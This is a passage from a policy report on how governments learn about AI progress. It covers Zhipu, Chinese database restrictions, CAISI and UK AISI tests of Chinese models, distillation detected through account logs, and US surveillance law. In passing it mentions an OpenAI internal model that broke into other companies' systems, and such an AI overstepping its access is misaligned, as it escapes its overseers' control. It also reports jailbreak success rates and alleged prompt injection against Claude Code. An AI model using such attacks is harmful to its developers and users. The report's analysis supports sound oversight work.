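The evidence on Zhipu's chips is contradictory. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which stops companies from selling it American technology without a license. eWeek reports that the listing limited Zhipu's access to some technology and suppliers. Zhipu, which had an obvious reason to reassure its investors, told them that it had not relied on anything covered by American export rules between 2022 and mid-2025, and that the listing had done it no material harm. McFaul and Bresnick cite reports that Zhipu trains on Huawei chips, and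 Mo and Baptista say it was expanding its use of Chinese ones. These sources don't establish which chips were in the data centers where Zhipu rented computing power.

Zhipu's ties to the state are clearer in finance than in military work. Eleven large investors, including funds owned by Beijing's city government, bought 70% of the shares on offer, but CGTN does not say how much the city's funds bought. American officials justified the Entity List decision by alleging that Zhipu worked with the Chinese military. Recorded Future (2025) later judged that the PLA had very likely used models from Zhipu, among others, to build intelligence tools. This does not confirm the allegation because, as with DeepSeek, the military could have used the models without the company's help.

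Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026) reported that the model ranked second on one public leaderboard for web development, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it "rocked the internet" by matching some leading American models at carrying out tasks independently. The model surprised many people, even though Zhipu was by then one of the best-documented AI companies in China. Zhipu's financial accounts for the months in which it finished the model came out about ten weeks after the release.

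An analyst would still not know how many chips Zhipu could use or how good its best internal model was. The public record also does not settle whether Zhipu trained GLM-5.2 partly on American models' outputs, how much of its research was done by AI, or whether it had classified contracts.

### The loss of Chinese databases

China passed a Data Security Law in 2021 and tightened its rules on sending data abroad in September 2022. By spring 2023, foreign researchers were losing access to several of the databases they relied on most. Users abroad could no longer open Qichacha and Tianyancha, which compile company records, according to Kitco's *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023). Bloomberg's *China restricts overseas access to corporate registry databases* (2023) reported that the financial data company Wind had cut off foreign clients from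 its company registry data. investingLive's *Access to China economic & financial databases at Wind Information* (2023), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that access to patents and procurement documents was also restricted.

On April 1, 2023, the academic database CNKI closed its collections of dissertations and conference papers to foreign users. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023) cites an estimate that CNKI holds more than 90% of China's scholarly publications. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* explains that China's internet regulator had ordered a security review of CNKI, saying that it held personal information and sensitive details of scientific achievements. The Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing was also motivated by alarm at American think tank studies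 based on these databases, and it named CSET among the think tanks. CSET confirmed that its CNKI access had changed but said it would carry on.

Other researchers also managed to continue their work, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). The large procurement studies of 2025 and 2026 support this. The restrictions probably do little to hinder research on training methods, since developers still post papers and models on foreign websites. They hinder research on ownership and military ties more, because it depends on Chinese registries and tenders.

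Restrictions on access to Chinese databases make published findings harder to check. Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual tenders because the documents were sensitive and no longer online, and asked readers with questions to contact them. Intelligence agencies can presumably still reach a closed database through a person or a computer in China, but that is secret collection, which a university cannot do.

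### How China follows foreign science

China has a far larger open-source system. CSET estimates that the system employs about 100,000 people, including collectors, analysts and field operatives. An earlier CSET paper, *Open-Source Intelligence for S&T Analysis*, put the number of collectors and analysts at more than 60,000. The two figures may cover different jobs, so they do not show that the system has grown. Both cover all of science and technology, and nobody has published a figure for AI alone.

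China's open-source intelligence system rests on statutes going back to 1958 and helped the country develop nuclear weapons. Its staff work under central direction in separate organizations at every level of government, and it has more than a dozen professional journals. According to CSET, American agencies mostly use open sources to support secret reporting, while Chinese officials turn to them first. This may be partly because the Chinese word *qingbao* means both "information" and "intelligence".

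The Chinese system also helps companies and laboratories acquire the technology it finds. *China Access To Foreign Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019) describes a service that monitors scientific literature around the clock, alongside programs that send students abroad, invite foreign experts and work through technical associations overseas. If an analyst finds a useful American paper, someone else in the system may be able to invite its author to China.

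China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) also buys open-source research. Recorded Future's *Private Eyes* describes a growing group of private companies, state firms and universities that supply this research. Some tenders collected by CSET were for software that would search news, social media and business data to forecast political events and new technology. A Chinese defense contractor says it has supplied the PLA with an open-source intelligence tool based on DeepSeek's models.

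Very little is public about how this system follows American AI developers. CSET's *Open Source Intelligence Is Indispensable for Countering Threats* says that the system's analysts pay particular attention to the United States, but no Chinese intelligence report on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has come to light. The analysts almost certainly read those companies' papers, published safety tests and job advertisements, since these are easy to find and written in English. But the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private, so Chinese analysts can query those models through an account but cannot examine their internals.

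Recorded Future thinks the PLA worries that foreign agencies could use AI to flood open sources with convincing false material. A fake research paper might lead a Chinese laboratory to pursue a method that does not work. Recorded Future also says Chinese counterintelligence could mislead foreign analysts in the same way.

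## Government tests of Chinese models and companies' own account records

American officials have tested released Chinese models since 2025 and publish many of the results. American developers have another source of evidence that doesn't require spying. They keep records of who uses their models, and some of those users work for Chinese competitors.

### CAISI's tests

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish its findings. The office has since changed its name. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, published by its parent agency, NIST, says the office coordinates with the intelligence community on evaluations.

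The first results came out on September 30, 2025, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

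Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model when it came out that November, but CAISI found it was only a modest improvement on V3.1. Both solved 40% of a set of hacking puzzles called Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Kimi had already caught up with GPT-5 in mathematics, scoring 93.1% on problems from a Stanford contest, compared with GPT-5's 91.8%.

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put Zhipu's new model level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The scores below are percentages from the July report.

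| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking puzzles | 70.5 | 48.4 | 32 (partly estimated) | 39.3 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78.0 | 60.7 | 43.8 | 41.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 81.0 | 87.1 | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 95.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 | 91.4 |
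| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100.0 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 98.6 |

The Chinese models are close on science and mathematics, where every model scores so near the maximum that the tests can no longer separate them. They are far behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps secret so that nobody can train on it. Some Chinese companies may train on the public tests, but differences in difficulty probably explain more of this contrast, because the gap is just as wide on CTF-Archive, which is also public.

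Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI for the next test, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The testers told the model to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

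### From scores to months

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations, to turn scores into a lag. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that equals one half when ability equals difficulty and rises toward one as ability increases further above difficulty. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results for all the models and tasks together. It then puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

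On that scale, GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points in May and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before V4 Pro.

DeepSeek's own figures differ from CAISI's and show V4 Pro performing about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI says it fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. That is a good answer to concerns about cherry-picking and faulty set-up, but outsiders still can't check PortBench, because its questions are kept secret to keep the answers out of training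 data.

Some private testers also rate Chinese models higher. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating cyberattacks and finding software flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI's hardest test measured whether a model could build a working attack from a flaw it did not have to find. Both sets of results may be right, because a model could be excellent at finding flaws and mediocre at exploiting them.

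CAISI also works for an administration that wants American AI to win. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). But the published results do not look tailored to that goal. In 2025 CAISI reported that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, and in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

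### Why a test gives a floor

A test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone with better instructions, better tools or a larger budget might get more out of it. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Zhipu for the mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that its set-up probably underestimates Chinese models slightly, because the institute did not tune it to suit them. Each attempt at the network attack was also limited to 100 million tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word), so a model that reasons at great length may run out while it is still making progress.

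A test result shows a model's minimum ability only under the conditions of the test. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that takes it over might still fail against a well-guarded bank. A model that has memorized the answers to a public benchmark will also score higher than its real ability warrants.

A released model's test results are a lower bound on what it can do, and a looser one on what its developer can do. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, it may already have had a better model. The released files would not reveal a stronger internal model, how much computing power it used or whether AI had helped design it. If a company began releasing its second-best model, its test results would make its progress appear to slow, even if it had not.

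Testing foreign models also depends on their developers' willingness to release them. CAISI downloads the weights of most Chinese models and runs them on its own servers, where the developer can't observe the tests. Kimi K3's weights were not yet public, and the two institutes ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on the 41 browser flaws alone. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it restricts access, American testers could lose much of this evidence.

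### The gap in what each side has built

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited the figure in testimony to Congress. Published estimates of the lag compare release dates, but an official who wants to know who is ahead needs to know when the companies finished their models.

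Suppose that American companies keep a finished model for three months before releasing it and Chinese companies for one. Nobody outside the companies knows the true averages, so these numbers are only illustrative. An American model released on January 1 was then ready on October 1. Its Chinese equal came out seven months later, on August 1, and was ready on July 1. From October to July is nine months:

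gap in models built = gap in models released + American holding time − Chinese holding time = 7 + 3 − 1 = 9 months

The same holding times can be applied to the newer estimates.

| Estimate | Subject | Gap in models released (months) | Gap in models built (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | General ability, average since 2023 | 7 | 9 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 10 |
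| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 | 8 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, both models | 4 to 7 | 6 to 9 |

Each month of error in the time a company holds a finished model before release changes the estimated gap by a month. If Chinese companies began holding their models for five months, perhaps on Beijing's orders, Epoch's seven-month gap would mean a real gap of five months. A recruited employee who knew when training had finished could therefore improve the estimate more than another round of benchmarks would.

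The gap in hacking ability between released models seems to be shrinking. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warned in July that its newer figure did not show whether open-weight models, which anyone can download, would match the recent leaps by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. The next month an American developer reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, according to a report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China. The lag on that one skill would be about four months.

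Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 had more than twice its predecessor's ability to write attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

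### What account records can reveal

Part of a Chinese model's score may come from distillation, which means training on the answers of the American models its developer is trying to match. To distill Claude or GPT, a developer has to send questions to the American company's servers and save the answers. The company can log the account, payment method, network address, time and text of each exchange.

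A single account used for distillation may look like any busy customer's, but investigators can find a pattern by comparing accounts. Hundreds may have been created in the same week, share a payment card and send slight variations of the same question day and night. The questions may cover law, chemistry and programming, a mix more typical of a training set than of a normal business. Many may ask the model to write out its reasoning step by step, which is especially useful for training. Network addresses can connect the accounts to a developer, unless the developer used resellers or proxies (intermediary computers that hide a request's origin).

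In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic said they had found such campaigns. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. In a memo to the House select committee on China, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its restrictions, including through third-party services that disguised the source of their requests, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. The same committee had already called distillation by DeepSeek "highly likely" in April 2025, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. It also estimated the American lead at about three months, when many people still put it at 18 months.

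These records can give some warning of a new model. Anthropic said that it caught a campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An intelligence analyst could have learned from the records that MiniMax was preparing a model and which skills it wanted to add. The records would not show how well the training worked. They also provide no information about a developer that never uses American models or that hides its use well.

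### The September 2026 advisory

The joint NSA, FBI and CISA advisory of September 8, 2026, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) called it the government's most detailed public account of the practice so far. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said that the six had taken billions of tokens from American models in millions of interactions since at least late 2024. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the allegations against each company.

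| Company | Allegation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organized campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, used for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | Extraction of written-out reasoning and reinforcement learning data, and attempts to trick Claude Code with planted instructions |
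| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies also described how the companies disguised their requests, such as by creating fraudulent accounts. They said DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. According to CyberInsider, they thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

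Their boldest claim, quoted by CyberScoop, was that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Account records are good evidence that someone copied many answers. They are weaker evidence that the answers were used to train a particular model, and weaker still that the model would have been much worse without those answers. The companies that keep the records have a commercial interest in the accusation, and outsiders cannot inspect the records.

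The volumes are small by the standards of AI training. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges ran to 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, over 400 times as many. But a small amount of the right data can greatly improve a model at the end of training, and 16 million exchanges would be more than enough to teach smaller models to reason well. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported doing this for several models with about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own R1.

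But a model's answers do not reveal how its makers designed it, so DeepSeek could not have copied sparse attention, its method for handling long texts with less computation, from Claude's replies. The word "core" is therefore probably too strong for DeepSeek, though it may be fair for a company with fewer ideas of its own.

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). An expert quoted by ASIS International said such beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". Graphistry separately claimed that GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Zhipu did not reply when Axios asked about that claim.

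### The House committees' report

The two House committees published their joint report on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation. They found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, mainly because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. They described free release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and warned that ordinary tests may miss some of the models' risks. They also found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and added that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models.

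The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies could explain why they chose Chinese models but were badly placed to know how those models had been trained. The committees based their finding on extraction on the September advisory and talks with American developers, so it does not independently confirm what the agencies and developers had already said. The committees also received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex and public annexes on Zhipu and state support. The classified material may contain better evidence, such as a Chinese company's own account of what it did with the answers.

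Better defenses would provide a rough test of the claim. If American companies shut out most of the distillers and the lag then grew from eight months to twelve, that would suggest that Chinese developers had relied heavily on copying. If the lag stayed at eight months, the agencies would have overstated how much copying helped. The test would work only if chip supplies stayed roughly the same, since a shortage could also slow the Chinese companies.

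## Legal limits on watching a country's own AI companies

An American agency that gets into a Chinese developer's computers may read the test scores of its internal models. Doing the same to OpenAI or Anthropic would usually be illegal, because both are US persons. To learn about their unreleased work, officials normally have to ask the companies or rely on a law that requires them to report it.

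### The rules for the agencies

Congress set the oldest limit in 1947, when it created the CIA. Under the National Security Act, now part of the U.S. Code (2020), the agency's director has "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions", so the CIA can't order a company to produce a document. It may do some work inside the United States. In 1975 the Rockefeller Commission investigated the agency's domestic activities, and its *Legal Analysis* concluded that all the CIA's functions must relate in some way to foreign intelligence.

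*Executive Order 12333* (1981, amended in 2008) provides most of the detail. It defines a US person as a citizen, a permanent resident, a group made up mostly of citizens or permanent residents, or a company incorporated in the United States that no foreign government controls. Under that definition, an OpenAI subsidiary incorporated in London would not be a US person. Nor would a Chinese engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, though other laws protect people in the United States.

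Under Executive Order 12333, intelligence agencies may collect only certain categories of information about US persons. These include information that is public or that the person concerned has agreed to give, and foreign intelligence, which the order defines as information about foreign governments, organizations and people, or international terrorists. Information about an American company training a model in Texas does not fit that definition, even if the model matters to national security. The order also bars agencies other than the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence to learn about US persons' domestic activities.

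The order also lets agencies use satellite photographs, provided nobody directed the satellite at a specific US person. This permission would not cover a planned series of pictures of Anthropic's data centers. Agencies may secretly place someone in an American organization only when it is essential and under special procedures. But they may buy services from companies without revealing who is paying, so the NSA could apparently subscribe to a released model under another name and test it.

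The attorney general approves each agency's detailed procedures. The CIA's current procedures took effect in March 2017, according to Lawfare's *The CIA’s New Guidelines Governing Publicly Available Information*. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Agency Intelligence Activities* divides collection about US persons into three levels.

| Level | Main methods | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Reading public information, or obtaining information with the consent of the person it concerns | None |
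| Standard | Interviewing people who know about the US person, asking existing sources, checking records | A chief of station or another senior operations officer |
| Special | Wiretaps, searches and anything else that would need a warrant in a criminal case | Generally forbidden to the CIA inside the United States; abroad, the CIA's director and general counsel, the attorney general and sometimes a court |

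CIA officers must use the least intrusive method that will work. They also may not ask a foreign service to do anything the procedures forbid them to do themselves, so the CIA could not ask Britain to bug an American laboratory.

Critics think the rules give the agencies too much discretion. The Intercept (2014) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency could collect information on US persons in 16 broad categories, including commercial organizations believed to have "some relationship" with foreign organizations or people. That category could have covered every frontier developer, since they all have foreign customers. The Defense Department rewrote its procedures in 2016. Only Congress can change the 1947 Act, but the president can rewrite the executive order and the attorney general can approve new procedures without a congressional vote.

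### Wiretaps and Section 702

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs most wiretapping for intelligence purposes inside the United States. Under Title I, the government must show a special court probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and an American company does not meet that definition merely by keeping its models secret.

Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, is much broader. The court approves a program for up to a year, and the agencies then choose individual targets without further court approval. They can require American phone, email and cloud companies to supply the targets' communications. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

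Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, intelligence agencies may not target anyone known to be in the United States, or a US person anywhere. They also may not target a foreigner abroad when the real purpose is to reach a particular person in the United States, a practice known as reverse targeting. FISA counts companies as persons, so the NSA could not read a Japanese investor's email to follow the progress of an American developer in which the investor holds shares.

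Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain valid until they expire. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, says the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court last gave its approval on March 17, 2026, which allows collection until March 2027. When Yahoo refused to comply during a similar gap in 2008, the court ruled against it.

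In November the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the power. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that the top Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to restore it before the new Congress arrived in January. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed renewal without major reforms, and have long wanted a warrant requirement. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defense bill.

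If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate Title I order for each target whose messages it wants from an American provider. That could reduce the intelligence it gets on Chinese AI. A Chinese general is plainly an agent of a foreign power, but a researcher at a private company such as Moonshot may not be, so the court might refuse an order for the researcher's American cloud account. The NSA could still try to intercept the researcher's messages abroad under Executive Order 12333.

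The lapse also seems to have removed a protection for Americans abroad. Another section of the repealed title, as printed in the U.S. Code, required an agency to get a court order before targeting a US person overseas, such as an Anthropic researcher visiting Tokyo, with methods that would need a warrant in the United States. Under the executive order, the attorney general must still find probable cause that the researcher is a foreign agent, but apparently doesn't need a judge's approval.

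AI developers may be among the companies that must supply communications under Section 702. If a foreign target uses ChatGPT, the government could probably order OpenAI to hand over the conversations. That might help identify a Chinese company engaged in distillation, but it would not give the government OpenAI's own research.

### Four cases

Suppose that Harbor, a fictional developer incorporated in Delaware, has an internal model much better than anything on sale.

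An NSA analyst may read Harbor's published papers, keep them and send them to colleagues because they are public, but needs a reason connected with the agency's work, such as comparing Harbor's training method with a Chinese company's. A leaked password does not make Harbor's internal website public, so using one to log in would be very different. Data for sale are harder to classify. An agency might buy phone location records from a broker and count how many Harbor employees worked through the night. Civil liberties groups want Congress to ban purchases of this kind of data without a court order.

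A Harbor engineer comes home from a conference in Shanghai and agrees to talk to the CIA. The agency may ask about the Chinese researchers the engineer met, what they said about their models and who seemed to be in charge. If the engineer remarks that the Chinese model is about as capable as Harbor's was in March, the officer may record the comparison, because it helps explain the foreign information. The CIA may also pass its notes to other agencies so they can judge whether the notes are relevant to their work.

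The officer should not then ask what Harbor's model can do now. Although the engineer has agreed to talk, the question is about Harbor, which has not agreed. Under the CIA's procedures, asking it would be standard collection against a US person. A senior officer could approve that only for an authorized purpose, and curiosity about an American company's research does not qualify. Recruiting the engineer to report secretly on Harbor would be even more serious.

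In the third case, the NSA intercepts two officials in Beijing discussing the test scores of Harbor's internal model. The collection is lawful because the officials are foreigners abroad and the NSA wants to know what the Chinese government knows. Their conversation is foreign intelligence even though it is partly about an American company. The NSA may keep it, and by law generally has five years to decide whether to keep an intercepted message longer.

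The NSA's report would normally call Harbor "a US company" unless readers needed its name to understand the intelligence. There are so few frontier developers that many readers could guess which one it was. Officials in Washington might learn Harbor's scores from intercepts of Chinese officials' communications before Harbor told them. They could ask the NSA to find out how the Chinese officials got the scores, but not to keep listening in the hope of learning more about Harbor.

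If the messages came through Section 702, an FBI agent would need a supervisor's or lawyer's approval and a written factual reason to search the database for Harbor's name. With narrow exceptions, the agent could not search solely for evidence of a crime. By the FBI's count, its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Critics object that the approval still comes from inside the FBI. Even a warrant requirement would apply only to searches about US persons.

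The FBI has the most freedom in the fourth case, a suspected spy on Harbor's staff. Under the attorney general's 2008 guidelines, agents can begin an assessment without specific evidence of wrongdoing. They may read public sources, conduct interviews and ask Harbor for its access logs, which the company would probably want to provide. An allegation can justify a preliminary investigation, and specific facts can justify a full one. To wiretap the suspect for intelligence purposes, the FBI needs a Title I order and must explain in its application why it believes the suspect is working for a foreign power.

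FBI agents would inevitably learn something about Harbor's internal model. If the suspect had copied its weights, the agents would want to know what the model could do, so the government could judge the damage. They could keep that information in the case file and share it with the CIA and NSA for counterintelligence. If Harbor refused to help, a grand jury could subpoena records relevant to the suspected crime. But the FBI may not use one suspected spy as an excuse to examine Harbor's whole research program.

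### Reporting laws and subpoenas

A government can obtain much of this information openly by requiring companies to report it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI did this under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defense. The order required developers to report information about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including training plans, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests.

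The requirement applied to training, so it covered models that a company might never release. Companies did not have to report models below the threshold or how much of their research was done by AI. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before the rule was final. A later president could try again if Congress has kept the survey power in force.

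California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. IFP notes that the plans required by SB 53 and by New York's RAISE Act cover internal models, but that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to report the internal model that broke into other companies' systems. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone.

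Several federal bills would go further, including the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). IFP says the bill would also require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. After the OpenAI break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on keeping models contained, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

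The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to covering what an intelligence analyst would want to know. It would require developers to report when an internal model had shown, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up or automate AI research. But a developer that never ran the right test might not know it had anything to report.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any not passed by early January will expire with the current Congress. A federal law could also reduce what governments learn. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a proposal that would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks but bar states for three years from enforcing laws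 on model development. If the federal disclosures were weaker than California's, governments would lose information.

Congressional committees can subpoena a developer's test results and question its executives under oath. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions for a study of their industry. Both methods can produce information about internal models, but they are slow. Company lawyers can spend months negotiating over the wording of a request, and by the time the company answers, it may have built better models than the ones it describes.

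### Whistleblowers

Employees may volunteer information that their company has not reported. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report company activities that they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger or violate the law. An engineer who trains models may not qualify. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report security flaws, legal violations or dangers to the public.

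Federal trade secret law protects anyone who discloses a secret to an official in confidence, but only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who told an official about a new model's capabilities just because they thought the government should know would have a much weaker defense against a lawsuit. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to reveal accidents than technical breakthroughs.

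### British law

British law depends less on nationality. MI6, the foreign intelligence service, gathers information about people outside the British Islands, while MI5 protects national security at home. GCHQ can work against targets at home or abroad. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister must approve an interception warrant as necessary and proportionate, and a senior judge must then review the decision.

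GCHQ could in principle intercept the communications of a British AI company in London if ministers and a judge accepted that national security required it. Curiosity about the company's next model would be a weak justification, especially if the company was already showing its models to the AI Security Institute by agreement. GCHQ also intercepts communications in bulk, but only those sent or received overseas. It needs a further warrant to pick out the messages of someone known to be in Britain.

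### Arguments over the limits

Civil libertarians can point to Operation CHAOS, which the CIA ran when its rules were looser. It began as a search for foreign influence on Vietnam War protesters and produced files on about 7,200 American citizens. An agency asked to find Chinese influence in AI companies could likewise end up with files on hundreds of innocent engineers who have relatives in China.

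AI developers also store the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people. An agency that entered a developer's computers to check on a model could read those conversations too. Officials might use what they learned about a company to punish it for criticizing the president or to help a competitor win a contract. The company might respond by telling CAISI less.

NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum on AI and national security, refers to laws protecting the privacy of "American citizens". EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that these laws protect all US persons, including noncitizens. The memorandum does not change the definition of a US person in Executive Order 12333, but its wording could encourage officials to treat permanent residents, who do a good deal of American AI research, as easier targets.

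The security argument is that the government could be the last to know about something dangerous. IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between a leading company's internal models and those the public can use, and could give the company great economic power or an advantage in hacking. The law requires companies to disclose almost none of the information needed to follow this. Executive Order 12333 restricts American intelligence agencies but not Chinese ones, so Beijing might learn of an American breakthrough before Washington did.

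This is a strong case for better information but a weak one for letting the CIA spy at home. A law could require complete test results and penalize false ones, whereas a secret source might supply only a rumor from a staff meeting. IFP, which does not ask for looser rules on domestic spying, wants CAISI to place staff inside the companies and Congress to make the companies disclose how they manage risk. But it opposes legal mandates for most of the other information it wants, including how companies divide their computing power and how much research they delegate to AI. Unless Congress goes further than IFP recommends, the government will depend on the companies to volunteer much of what it most wants to know.

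## What developers show the government before release

Since 2023 the leading American developers have let government testers try some of their models before release. Neither the United States nor Britain requires this by law, so each government sees what the companies agree to show it.

### The first agreements

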